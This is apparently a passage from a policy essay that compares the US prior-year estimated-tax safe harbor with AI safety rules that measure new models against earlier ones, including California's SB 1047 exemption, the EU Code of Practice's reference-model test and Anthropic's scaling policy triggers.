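Every exclusion that has lasted in federal law depends on facts from earlier years. Taxpayers can generally find out before the first instalment whether they filed a return, how long the tax year was, whether a company owed tax and whether its income had reached $1 million. The 1991 test depended on the current year's growth, and Congress abandoned it after two years. A safe harbor that excludes people whose income is about to rise sharply requires them to predict the rise, which the safe harbor was supposed to make unnecessary.

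California shows that a test based on the current year can survive if it is simple. The state's Franchise Tax Board requires people with an adjusted gross income of $1 million or more in the current year ($500,000 for married people filing separately) to base their instalments on that year's tax. The test depends only on the size of that income, not on how it compares with the previous year's. But someone who unexpectedly sells a business in November can still lose the option of relying on the previous year's tax.

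Congress has been much less willing to let large companies rely on last year's tax. A large company can defer far more tax than a freelancer, judging by the $289,000 saving in the earlier example, and it usually has accountants who can track its profit during the year. These are plausible reasons for the stricter rule, but Congress probably also wanted to collect revenue sooner, a motive with no counterpart in AI safety. The leading AI developers are large and fast-growing. The rule for individuals would protect them no matter how quickly their models improved, while the rule for large corporations would require them to rely mainly on measurements taken during the run.

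## Why a law may accept a past measurement in place of a forecast

Congress lets the consultant pay instalments based on last year's $40,000 tax bill, even though the consultant knows this year's will be $100,000. Legal scholars and economists have explained why a legislature might accept a past figure instead of a forecast, mostly in work about legal rules in general. Their explanations also show what must be true for such a rule to be a good one.

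### A safe harbor and its neighbors

A safe harbor provides by rule that particular facts comply with the law and lead to no penalty. *The Truth About Safe Harbors* (Morse, 2025) describes it as "otherwise silent". Conduct outside the safe harbor may still be lawful if it satisfies the general rule. For example, a consultant who pays less than the prior-year amount has still paid enough if the instalments cover 90% of this year's tax.

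Lawyers use the term "safe harbor" loosely, for several legal devices that work differently. Congress almost never labels a provision a safe harbor, according to *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors* (Davies 2026). Judges and officials supply the label, so it appears in only a handful of section titles in the US Code but in the annotations to hundreds of sections.

An exemption removes the duty altogether. *Rolling Back the Repo Safe Harbors* (Morrison, Roe and Sontchi, 2014) discusses repurchase agreements, which are in effect very short-term secured loans. These agreements are exempt from core rules of the Bankruptcy Code, such as the automatic stay that stops creditors from collecting once a debtor files for bankruptcy. The provisions are called safe harbors, but they leave the lenders with no duty to meet. The law on estimated tax has both an exemption and a safe harbor. A person who had no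 tax liability last year is exempt, whereas the consultant must still pay $44,000 on time.

A rebuttable presumption holds until someone produces evidence against it. The EU's compute threshold works this way, since a provider may try to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. If the prior-year rule were only a presumption, the IRS could rebut it by producing the contract the consultant signed in January. Cauble's *Safe Harbors in Tax Law* (2014) treats presumptions and safe harbors as related hybrids of rules and standards. A presumption of compliance that nobody could rebut would have the same effect as a safe harbor.

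A good-faith defense, such as the reasonable-cause defense for late tax returns, depends on what people knew or how carefully they acted. Lawyers call the protection for company forecasts a safe harbor, but it also depends partly on what people knew. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors who sue over a forecast generally lose if they cannot prove that the people who made it knew it was false.

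Finally, a law may protect people for using an approved method. More than a million US employers a year check new employees against a federal database called E-Verify. An employer who does so faces no penalty if the employee later turns out to be ineligible to work, as Texas Law's *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025) explains. This safe harbor protects employers for following a procedure, while the consultant only has to pay the right amount.

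Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, notes that many US laws reduce liability for organizations with "effective" internal compliance programs, but finds little evidence that such programs prevent misconduct. A law that protected AI developers for completing an approved forecasting exercise could have the same weakness. A prior-period rule would instead require a definite amount of preparation.

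### Rules, standards and uncertainty

A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) defines the difference by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while courts or officials give a standard its content afterward. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, because people who want to comply have to predict what a court will decide, and the court then has to decide it. Rules are therefore most attractive when the same question comes up often. Kaplow also expects people to follow the law more closely when they can easily find out what it requires.

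The prior-year safe harbor takes little work to write and apply, even compared with other rules. Congress only had to write a formula, and each taxpayer already had to calculate the number it uses for their last return.

A vague standard can also change how much care people take. Calfee and Craswell (1985) analyzed this effect in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, which became a journal article in 1986. They imagine a firm that chooses how much risk, *x*, to impose on others, such as a railroad whose sparks may set fire to nearby fields. More risk brings the firm a larger benefit, B(*x*), but imposes a larger cost, L(*x*), on others. The best level for society, *x*\*, is the point at which a little more risk would raise the cost to others by as much as it raised the firm's benefit.

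If the law sets a known limit at *x*\*, the firm goes exactly to the limit. If the limit is uncertain, the firm knows only the probability, F(*x*), that a court will find a given level of risk unlawful. Suppose that a firm found liable must pay for all the harm it caused. Its expected gain is then

B(*x*) − F(*x*)L(*x*)

and the effect of a little more risk on that gain, starting from *x*\*, is

[1 − F(*x*\*)]L′(*x*\*) − F′(*x*\*)L(*x*\*)

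where the prime marks mean rates of change. The first term is positive because the firm may escape liability and so expects to bear only part of any extra harm. This tempts it to take too much risk. The second term is negative because more risk also raises the chance of having to pay for everything, including harm that a lawful firm could have caused for free. This pushes the firm toward too much caution. Either effect can win, even if courts are equally likely to err in each direction.

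The result changes if a liable firm pays only for the harm beyond what the limit allowed. A firm just over the line then pays almost nothing, so the second term disappears and uncertainty can only lead to too much risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit is 4*x* − *x*² and the harm is *x*², which makes the best level 1. The court's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere within 25% of that level, or, in a vaguer legal system, anywhere within 75% of it. The firm's most profitable choices are:

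| A liable firm pays for | Limit within 25% of the best level | Limit within 75% of the best level |
|---|---|---|
| All the harm it caused | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Only the harm above the limit | 1.13 | 1.22 |

The estimated-tax penalty belongs in the second row, because the IRS charges interest only on the shortfall. A taxpayer who has only the 90% rule to follow might earn 4% on spare cash and owe 7% on any shortfall. An extra dollar paid in April then costs 4% in lost interest and saves 7% only if the instalment would otherwise have been too small. The taxpayer does best to stop paying once the chance of falling short drops to 4/7, or about 57%, which means aiming below the median of their own forecast. Uncertainty alone would not make this taxpayer overpay, so the case for the prior-year rule has to rest more on the trouble it saves.

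An AI law could use a different kind of penalty. If developers that prepared too little had to stop a training run, or pay a fine that didn't depend on the size of the gap, they might well prepare too much to be sure of complying. A safe harbor would then reduce this distortion. That would be less clearly desirable than in the model, which assumes that the cost of extra caution is known and counts it as a loss like any other.

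In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov find that legal uncertainty leaves firms worse off when enforcement is targeted, meaning that larger departures from the law are more likely to attract enforcement (CLS Blue Sky Blog summary, 2017). A firm can adjust its conduct when uncertainty increases, but it gains little by doing so, while the greater chance of a regulator's disapproval harms it directly. Baker and Raskolnikov use this to explain why large corporations lobby for clear rules and will accept less favorable ones to get them.

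A legislature can set a higher requirement in exchange for certainty about compliance. High earners, for example, can avoid the federal underpayment penalty by paying 110% of last year's tax. The extra 10% works as this kind of exchange, whatever Congress intended. AI developers might similarly agree to prepare for much more growth in capability than they expect if doing so settled whether they had complied.

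### How a safe figure attracts conduct

People adjust their conduct toward a known limit, and *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (Morse 2016) examines this effect for safe harbors. A "sure shipwreck," the reverse of a safe harbor, is a rule that identifies some conduct as certainly unlawful and leaves the rest to a general standard. Morse argues that the two create different incentives. A post on the article, *convergence versus bunching* (2015), suggests applying the idea to the price of coffee that lobbyists buy.

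Morse gives Texas Law a similar example. If the government tells lobbyists that it won't question spending of up to $10 on an official's food and drink, they will tend to spend exactly $10. Those who would have spent $4 will feel free to spend more, and those who would have spent $15 will cut back. A rule that only banned spending above $50 would not give lobbyists a safe figure to aim for.

This can lead people who were doing better than a threshold to do only enough to meet it. In 2004, the Texas Education Agency told school districts that they would not raise an audit flag by having 8.5% or less of their students in special education. Over the next decade, the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. The policy did not make a higher share unlawful, but administrators wanted to avoid audits. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand.

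An AI safe harbor could have the same effect. A developer that would have prepared for a much stronger model could save money and time by preparing only for its last measured model plus the margin. Competitors that did so would put pressure on the rest to do the same. The loss of accuracy would therefore extend to developers that would otherwise have done enough.

A safe harbor can also harm people outside it. Some employers may refuse to hire anyone whom E-Verify doesn't confirm, including people whose names the database has misspelled, even though the law allows other proof. Morse attributes such harm to intermediaries that want to save money, avoid risk or protect their more powerful stakeholders. In AI, a cloud company might refuse to rent chips to a new developer that had no measured model, even though the law did not forbid it.

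### Five premises

A law can sensibly use a past period's figure in place of a forecast if five premises hold at least roughly. The first four concern the figure and what happens when it proves too low, and the fifth is a judgment about the result.

1. Both sides accept the method that produced the past figure. For estimated tax, the method is the previous year's return. Later corrections generally don't disturb the figure. That makes the number certain but not necessarily right, and people who understated last year's income also get a lower safe amount this year.

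2. The margin covers ordinary growth, or the shortfall is tolerable. Tax law relies on the second alternative. A 10% margin is far too small for someone like the consultant, but the government loses only the use of the money for some months.

3. The regulated party can't cheaply lower the past figure. Most people would have to earn less to reduce last year's tax, which is a poor way to save on a penalty. Timing is the weak point. A consultant who sends a December invoice in January delays the tax on that income and also reduces the next year's safe instalments.

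4. The regulated party can make good a shortfall later at a known price. The consultant pays the remaining $56,000 by April 15, and the IRS publishes the interest rate for anyone who pays late. The premise fails for people who have already spent the money.

5. The certainty gained is worth the accuracy lost. This depends partly on the other four, since errors matter less when they are small and easy to correct. It also depends on who relies on the safe harbor, and what they know.

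### People who know that the figure is wrong

The errors of the prior-year rule do not average out, because the prior-year amount helps only people whose tax has risen. Everyone else can pay 90% of this year's bill instead. The government therefore never gains from an error in last year's figure, and the people who benefit most are those for whom it is furthest below this year's tax. Many of them, like the consultant, know from the start that the figure is too low.

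Protecting a single taxpayer costs the government a modest amount. At a short-term interest rate of 4%, it would pay about $1,230 to borrow the $46,000 that the consultant held back over eight months. To deny protection only to people who expected a higher bill, the IRS would have to establish what the consultant believed in January, and a dispute over that could easily cost the two sides more than $1,230. Across millions of returns, the rule saves a large amount of effort.

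The comparison can be put as a condition. A proxy is worth having if, in the average case,

forecasting and disputes avoided + better incentives > shortfall among those who rely on the proxy × harm per unit of shortfall

The right-hand side must use the shortfall among people who choose the proxy, which will be larger than the shortfall in the whole population. In tax, the harm per unit of shortfall is an interest rate. Nobody has a comparable figure for an AI model that turns out to be much more capable than its security allows for, and the harm could grow much faster than the gap between the two.

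The IRS deals with millions of taxpayers, whereas only a few companies train the most advanced models. By Kaplow's reasoning, a regulator with so few cases has less need of a mechanical rule and could examine each forecast. The Treasury bears the cost of the consultant's certainty, and it receives the unpaid tax in April. Giving a developer the same certainty could harm people who have no dealings with it, and a later payment might not fully compensate them.

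The case for an AI safe harbor therefore has to rest on the other benefits of certainty. Uncertain law can discourage useful activity. *Fair use harbors* (2007) argues that artists avoid lawful borrowing from copyrighted works because they cannot predict what courts will treat as fair use, and proposes fixed amounts of copying that would always qualify. The strength of this argument for AI depends on the value of the training runs that developers would otherwise delay or abandon. Someone who thinks a six-week delay is a precaution with little downside will find this argument weak.

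A stronger argument is that a law that considered what developers knew would give them reason to avoid forecasts or keep them vague, and regulators would lose some of the most useful warnings they could get. If the law withdrew the safe harbor from any developer that knew its next model would exceed the assigned level, an internal forecast of a large jump in ability would become evidence against the company. Under a safe harbor that ignored knowledge, as the tax rule does, a developer could report that it expected a large jump and keep its protection.

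The drawback of this candor is that a company could state that its precautions were likely to be inadequate and go ahead without penalty. A law could reduce the problem by requiring the forecast, basing the penalty only on the proxy, and letting the regulator use the forecast for other purposes, such as deciding which runs to inspect. But if the regulator could also stop a run because of the forecast, developers would again have a reason to distort it.

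Lawmakers can also try to separate people who exploit a safe harbor from those who merely use it, without examining anyone's intent. *Who's Naughty and Who's Nice?* (2013) treats tax planning as a screening problem, where a good condition burdens planners more than ordinary taxpayers. The prior-year rule does very little of this screening.

*Progressive Tax Procedure* (Blank and Glogower 2021) proposes adjusting procedural rules to taxpayers' means, with different rules for those with high incomes. The 110% rate and the limits on large corporations already follow that pattern. Adjusting rules by size would distinguish less among AI developers, because most frontier developers are large.

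The 1991 growth test was also meant as a screen, but it depended on income that taxpayers had not yet earned. AI developers are better placed in one respect, because they choose the compute budget for a training run before it starts. A law could deny the safe harbor to runs that used, say, more than three times the compute of the last measured model, and developers would know in advance whether they qualified. The test would not catch a large gain in capability that came from better algorithms.

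## AI rules and bills that compare a new model with an earlier one

Lawmakers have already proposed or adopted rules that compare new AI models with earlier ones. In 2024, California's legislature considered a bill that would have spared some developers most of their pre-training duties if they could point to a suitable earlier model. The European Union has accepted a similar comparison for finished models since 2025. Both are meant for new models that are no more capable than the old one, whereas the prior-year tax rule helps people whose tax has gone up. Some company policies and a recent draft bill in Congress allow for growth, but they use the earlier model to decide when to test or how fast to proceed.

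### California's limited duty exemption

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in February 2024. The June 5 draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft by sophisticated attackers, build a way to shut it down, and write a detailed safety protocol that named the tests it would use. The developer also could not have started training if there was still an unreasonable risk of the model causing a catastrophe, such as an attack with a weapon of mass destruction or $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

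The bill's limited duty exemption, called a "positive safety determination" in earlier drafts, freed a developer from nearly all of these duties if the developer could give reasonable assurance that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The bill specified that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. A developer could claim the exemption after training by testing the model, or before training by comparing the planned model with an existing one.

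To claim it before training, the developer had to determine that the planned model would have "equal or lesser general capability" than one of two kinds of reference model:

- a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities"
- a model that already had a limited duty exemption

The spring drafts also required the new model to score lower than the reference model on every relevant benchmark (a standard test used to compare models). The reference model did not have to be the developer's own. The bill gave the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, until July 2026 to publish guidance on the thresholds and benchmarks for these comparisons.

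Suppose developer A plans a model stronger than any that qualifies as a reference. A has to take all the precautions before training, even if it then tests the finished model, finds no hazardous capability, and claims the exemption. Developer B can now point to A's model and skip the precautions for a weaker model. A can do the same for a weaker model of its own, but not for its next, stronger one. The consultant whose tax rose from $40,000 to $100,000 is in A's position, but the tax rule protects the consultant. California's exemption would have helped developers that were behind, while those at the front would still have had the full set of duties.

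Few developers could have used the comparison at first. The bill's author told senators that the largest models in spring 2024 had probably used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold. Developers therefore had no exempt models to compare against, and a general-purpose model large enough for the bill to cover would usually have been stronger than the smaller models it did not cover.

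California's margin also differed from the tax rule's. It was an unspecified "reasonable margin for safety" between the new model and a hazardous capability, with no allowance for growth from the old model to the new one. The tax rule sets a high earner's safe harbor at 110% of the prior year's tax, and the AI safe harbor under discussion would also add an allowance to the old figure.

### Errors made before training

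A developer that claimed the exemption had to send the Frontier Model Division a certificate, under penalty of perjury, explaining the basis for its claim, but it did not need the division's approval. Perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so an honest misjudgment would not have been a crime. An executive might still have hesitated to swear to the abilities of a model that did not yet exist.

The bill treated a developer that had made a good-faith error as having complied if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the duties it had skipped. For example, if training ended on June 1 and tests then showed that the model was stronger than its reference, the developer had until July 1 to report this and could not operate the model until it had put its security and safety protocol in place.

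This is the kind of true-up an AI safe harbor would need, in which the developer acts on an assumption, measures the result, and makes up any shortfall. It would have protected the developer from a civil penalty of up to 10% of the compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or up to $10 million and $30 million on a $100 million run.

The correction would have come too late for some of the duties, however. A developer can't go back and secure the weights during training, and later security wouldn't recover weights that had already been copied. The draft also defined the theft of a model's weights as a reportable safety incident only if the model was not exempt. Until the developer discovered its error, it could have lost a dangerous model to thieves without any duty to report the theft.

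Unlike the tax rule, the protection also took into account what the developer knew. An exemption counted as "unreasonable", and gave no relief, if the developer had overlooked reasonably foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its testing. A risk or weakness was foreseeable if, by the time the developer released the model, it had already been identified by another developer of a comparable model, a federal or state standards agency, or a testing organization cited by one of those agencies. The draft did not require the other developer to have published its finding. A reported good-faith error did not count as unreasonable, so in a dispute the state would have had to work out what the developer believed before starting the run.

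The bill also had no rule for an exemption that depended on another exemption. If A's model lost its exemption because A had tested it badly, the reference for B's model would no longer have met the condition, and B might have learned this only from a lawsuit.

### Two more comparisons in the bill

Until June 2024, the bill also covered smaller training runs if developers could expect the resulting model to match what 10^26 operations would have achieved in 2024. This was another way to compare new models with past ones. It was meant to keep the law effective as better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same compute. Effective compute addresses the same problem. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, found the clause unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks to use.

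Wiener replaced the clause with the $100 million minimum. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024), pointed out that this reversed how the bill's coverage would change over time. The old definition would have covered cheaper models as algorithms improved, while the new one would let developers train ever larger models before reaching the minimum as chip prices fell.

The other comparison dealt with modified models. The June draft treated a copy of an existing model as a "derivative", exempt from most duties, even after another company had trained it further. But if the extra training used more than 25% of the compute spent on the original, the result counted as a new model and the company took on the duties itself. Mowshowitz, who had suggested a rule of this kind, called the change a big improvement.

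The 25% figure is a fixed margin over an earlier model, measured in compute. It is easy to check, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, gives a reason to doubt such margins, because a little further training can change how a model behaves. The committee replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the compute that brought a model under the bill, and then questioned whether original developers could vouch for copies altered that much. According to OpenAI, its models begin to behave differently after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens (pieces of words). By a leaked estimate, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

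Training a model on a hundred more examples may stop it from refusing to help build weapons, even though it won't teach the model how to build them if its earlier training didn't. The amount of compute added is therefore a poor guide to whether safeguards trained into the earlier model still work in the later one.

### Why California removed the exemption

Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce criticized the exemption from the start. They argued that developers would have to train a model to learn whether it was safe but could not train it until they knew. This "perpetual catch-22," they said, would prevent developers from training frontier models.

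The Senate Judiciary Committee answered this objection in April. It explained in its analysis that developers only had to determine before training whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities. The committee expected that most could not. Those developers could still train their models if they took the required precautions. By June, Wiener had made the assessment optional, but the Chamber was still making the same argument in nearly the same words.

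The Assembly committee accepted this objection. It found it confusing to expect developers to assess a model "before it exists", and it quoted the Chamber to explain why this put them in an impossible position. It also objected that the bill assumed models above a certain size were inherently risky, so exempting some of them completely made little sense. The committee's amendments removed the exemption and required every developer of a covered model to set up a safety program and carry out basic risk assessments. The committee approved the amended bill 8–0 on June 18, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

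The catch-22 argument was wrong about the bill as a whole, since a developer without an exemption could still train. It was also weak as an objection to the comparison with an earlier model, which the committee's discussion of the exemption did not mention. The earlier model already existed, so anyone with access could test it. The developer still had to predict that the new model would be no stronger. This prediction is fairly safe for a much smaller run using the same methods, but harder to make when the methods have changed.

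If a rule assigned a capability level to the planned run, the developer would not have to make even this prediction. It would prepare for the last measured model plus the fixed margin, whatever it expected the run to produce. The committee's objection is weaker against such a rule, because a safe harbor specifies how much to prepare and does not excuse anyone from preparing.

Mowshowitz had defended the exemption less than two weeks before the committee removed it. He wrote that a developer only had to point out that its model was less capable than the most capable harmless models, and that opponents had "willfully misrepresented that clause over and over". At least one supporter of the bill regretted the removal, arguing that it raised costs for developers behind the frontier without making anyone safer.

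Wiener made further concessions in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* records that the amendments eliminated the Frontier Model Division in response to complaints about institutional overhead. The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. No developer claimed the exemption, so there is no evidence of how often developers would have misjudged their models or how many would have reported the mistake.

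### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code

The EU's version of the idea is in force, but only for companies that opt in. The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published on July 10, 2025, sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta had not signed by August 2025 and is not on the Commission's list.

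The Commission says that signing the code gives companies more legal certainty than proving compliance in other ways. Under the code's own terms, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the code is not a safe harbor in the strict sense.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) applies to models with systemic risk, which the EU identifies partly by a compute threshold. Before releasing such a model, a company has to identify the large-scale harms the model could cause, test for them, decide whether the risks are acceptable, and add safeguards if they are not. It reports all this to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Every company has to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

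Appendix 2 reduces the work for a model that resembles one already shown to be acceptable. The older model, called a "safe reference model", must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before July 10, 2025, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has received the report.
- The company knows enough about it. The code assumes this for the company's own models and for others whose weights and other necessary information it can obtain.
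- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The first condition lets companies use older models that never went through the new assessment. Congress similarly let taxpayers use the figure on last year's original return. Both rules accept a baseline that already exists, without requiring anyone to reassess it. But under the code's third condition, a company can't rely on an old model that it has reason to think is dangerous.

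A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it passes three tests against the reference:

1. The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on all the relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
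3. No known difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think it has grown.

The company applies the tests to one risk at a time. A model that is better than its predecessor at writing software but no better at biology might pass the tests for biological weapons and fail those for cyberattacks. An AI safe harbor could likewise set a separate level for each ability, because a single overall figure would hide a jump in one of them.

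### The margin in the EU test

The code also requires "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors and gaps in what the company knows about the reference model, but it doesn't specify a number. Suppose the reference scored 62% on a cyberattack benchmark and the new model scored 61%, and either score could be off by two points. The new model appears to pass, but its true score could be 63% and the reference's 60%, so a cautious company would want a wider gap before relying on the result. The company decides how much wider the gap should be, subject to the AI Office's view.

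This margin covers measurement error, while the 15% margin that Congress set for foreign income covers growth since the last measurement. An AI safe harbor would need to allow for both. If testers failed to bring out the last measured model's full capabilities, its score would be too low, and a margin sized only for growth would be too small from the start.

Another part of the chapter describes a broader margin for judging whether a model's risks are acceptable. This margin must account for possible gains in capability after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out all of a model's abilities, and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. The last item is useful because a regulator could set a margin based on how far off past assessments were.

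### What the comparison saves

A model that passes the tests escapes four duties. The company does not have to:

- bring in independent outside evaluators before release
- give outside evaluators free access to the model after release
- send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, if the model passes for every risk identified
- publish a summary of the report

In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organization SaferAI, gives the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together, using Anthropic's names Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, most of the effort goes into Opus, and Campos expects very few specific tasks for the smaller models.

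Under the EU code, the company still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks, maintain its safeguards and security, track serious incidents, and explain in its report why the reference model and the new model both qualify. The duties it can skip mostly concern outside checks and publicity. California's exemption would have removed the precautions, so a mistake about whether a model qualifies should do less damage under the EU code.

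The EU approach treats the comparison as valid until someone shows otherwise. If the reference model loses its status, for example because researchers discover that it can do something dangerous, the company has six months to find another or to meet all the duties it had skipped. During that time the newer model can stay on the market with less outside scrutiny, unless the company has reason to think that the newer model's risks are no longer acceptable. Neither the tax rule nor California's bill provided for a reference losing its status.

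The EU code also seems to prevent long chains of comparisons. A reference model that reached the market after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped parts of it because it resembled another model has arguably not done so. Without this limit, a company could compare each model with the one before it and disregard a small gain every time, even though ten successive gains of 3% compound to about 34%.

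A company can't establish the status until it has a trained version of the model to test, because the second test requires benchmark scores. Before the run, it can only guess that its small model will be weaker than its large one. Appendix 2 therefore does little to help a developer decide how to secure a run that has not started.

### Security and open models

The code requires companies to protect a model's weights from theft throughout its life, but exempts any model less capable than at least one that anyone can download, probably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. This exemption can matter during training.

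The reference point here is the strongest open model available, whoever made it. It rises as better open models are released, without any action by the company that relies on it. Because open models are hard to withdraw once people have copied them, the company is unlikely to lose this baseline, whereas it could lose a safe reference model through an AI Office decision or a new discovery.

Despite the exemption, a company planning a training run still has to forecast how capable its model will become. The model starts with no capabilities and may overtake the best open model partway through the run, at which point security becomes mandatory. A company that expects this would be wise to have its protections ready at the start, because pausing a large run to install them is expensive. The chapter allows companies to add security in stages as capability grows, but it requires them to set their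 security goal with their models' expected capabilities in mind.

The same chapter requires a second forecast. For each major risk, companies must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their existing models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. The earlier model provides the baseline, but it gives no protection to a company that misjudges the date. The forecast goes into the company's safety framework, which the AI Office can read, so the regulator gets some warning without having to penalize each error. This resembles the arrangement suggested earlier, in which a developer reports its forecast and the penalty depends only on the proxy.

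### Company triggers based on growth

Companies also need a rule during development for when a test result is too old to rely on, because they can't run their most thorough tests every day. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example of such a rule in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It wrote the document to show companies what a framework under the EU code and California's later AI law might look like.

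In METR's example, the company runs light, possibly automated tests each time effective compute doubles, after each stage of later training, before giving new teams access, and before using the model for major internal work. At each point, it works out which risk level the model has reached and adds the matching safeguards. A full assessment follows before release.

The choice of multiple determines how much can happen between tests. If a company tests at every *k*-fold increase in compute, the share of the total that it may have spent since the last test is at most

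1 − 1/*k*

Even under the stricter twofold trigger, a model that passed its last test could use half of the whole run's compute before the next test, and under a fourfold trigger it could use three quarters. METR does not explain why it chose two. Its draft leaves a blank for the company to justify the trigger points.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when the company must strengthen its safeguards. A former rule in the policy, which applied from October 2024, required a new comprehensive assessment once a model was notably more capable than the last model assessed this way. The policy defined this as at least a fourfold increase in effective compute in areas relevant to serious risks. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements also triggered an assessment, even if effective compute had not increased that much.

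This rule came closest of any in this section to "last measured model plus a fixed margin". If a new model was below the fourfold compute threshold, Anthropic could treat its last full result as good enough for that model. The second condition, a time limit, covered gains from later training that a compute multiple alone would have missed. A legal safe harbor might need a similar limit so that a developer could not keep relying on a measurement several years old.

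Anthropic's old policy, however, used its margin to postpone a test. The company did not have to prepare for a model four times as advanced as the last one, and if the new model was 3.9 times as advanced, it could keep the safeguards it had chosen for the old one. A larger multiple would therefore have meant less protection, whereas a larger margin in an AI safe harbor would mean more, because it would raise the required safeguards further above those for the last measured model.

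Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the policy now relies mainly on risk reports that the company publishes at intervals. It also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, which applies if the acceleration is either observed or expected. On November 10, 2026, in an amended securities filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It said it had based the judgment on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in its current models.

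This is an awkward case for a rule that relies on the last measured model. By Anthropic's account, its existing models did not provide the grounds for crossing the threshold. If the law had allowed it to rely on those models alone, it could have waited. Adding a fixed margin would have changed the outcome only if the margin had been large enough to put the existing models over the threshold. Anthropic instead acted on its forecast, which suggests that a company close to the work can sometimes see a change coming before measurements show it.

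The statement is limited evidence, because companies listing their shares have strong reasons to disclose anything investors might later accuse them of hiding. The policy was also voluntary, and no fine depended on the answer. A company facing penalties for its forecasts might have been slower to say it expected to cross a threshold.

### A legal limit on growth

The US Congress has begun to consider regulating how fast AI capabilities grow. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require such limits, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The bill would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block dangerous models. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

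Any limit on growth requires an earlier measurement, an agreed unit and a period of time. Suppose a regulator allowed a capability score to rise by no more than 50% every six months, and a company's last model scored 100 on January 1. A model finished on July 1 could then score up to 150, and one finished the following January up to 225. To enforce the limit, the regulator would need a test that both sides accepted and whose scale was consistent from 100 to 225. An AI safe harbor would need the same kind of test, so work on either rule would help the other.

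If the July model unexpectedly scored 200, the company would have broken the growth limit, even if it had planned honestly. But under a safe harbor with a 50% margin, it would owe no penalty for preparing too little, as long as it had prepared for 150. A law could combine the two rules by setting the safe harbor's margin equal to the growth allowed during the run. A company that kept within the limit would then never exceed the level it had prepared for, and one whose scores were rising too fast could stop the run at 150.

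A strict limit would remove the safe harbor's main danger, since the protection would no longer extend to models far beyond the assigned level. It would also remove much of the appeal to developers, because a safe harbor is most valuable to someone who can't foresee the result, and the developer would again be responsible for that result. The developer could manage the risk only by testing often during the run, much as large corporations base tax payments on income measured a few months earlier.

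The table compares the prior-year tax rule with the AI rules and drafts described above. California's bill would also have excused a developer whose model proved stronger than its reference, but only if the developer made the error in good faith, reported it in time, and stopped operating the model. The tax rule protects people from the underpayment penalty however much their tax rises, even if they expected the increase.

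| Rule | Reference point | Margin | Timing | Protection | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US prior-year tax rule | Last year's tax | None, or 10% for high earners | During the tax year | No underpayment penalty, however high this year's tax | Pay the rest by April 15 |
| California SB 1047 exemption (2024 draft, never law) | A model outside the bill that plainly lacks hazardous capabilities, or an exempt model | None for growth; an unspecified distance from danger | Before training | Relief from nearly all duties | Report within 30 days of the end of training; stop operating the model until compliant |
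| EU code, similarly safe models | A model released before July 10, 2025, or fully assessed since | None for growth; an unspecified allowance for error | After training | Less outside testing, reporting and publicity | Six months to find a new reference or comply in full |
| EU code, security exemption | Any more capable model that the public can download | None | Throughout the model's life | No security commitment | Security required once the model is no longer inferior |
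| Anthropic's policy from October 2024 (since replaced) | The last model to undergo a full assessment | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | During development | No new full assessment below the trigger | New assessment, then stronger safeguards if needed |
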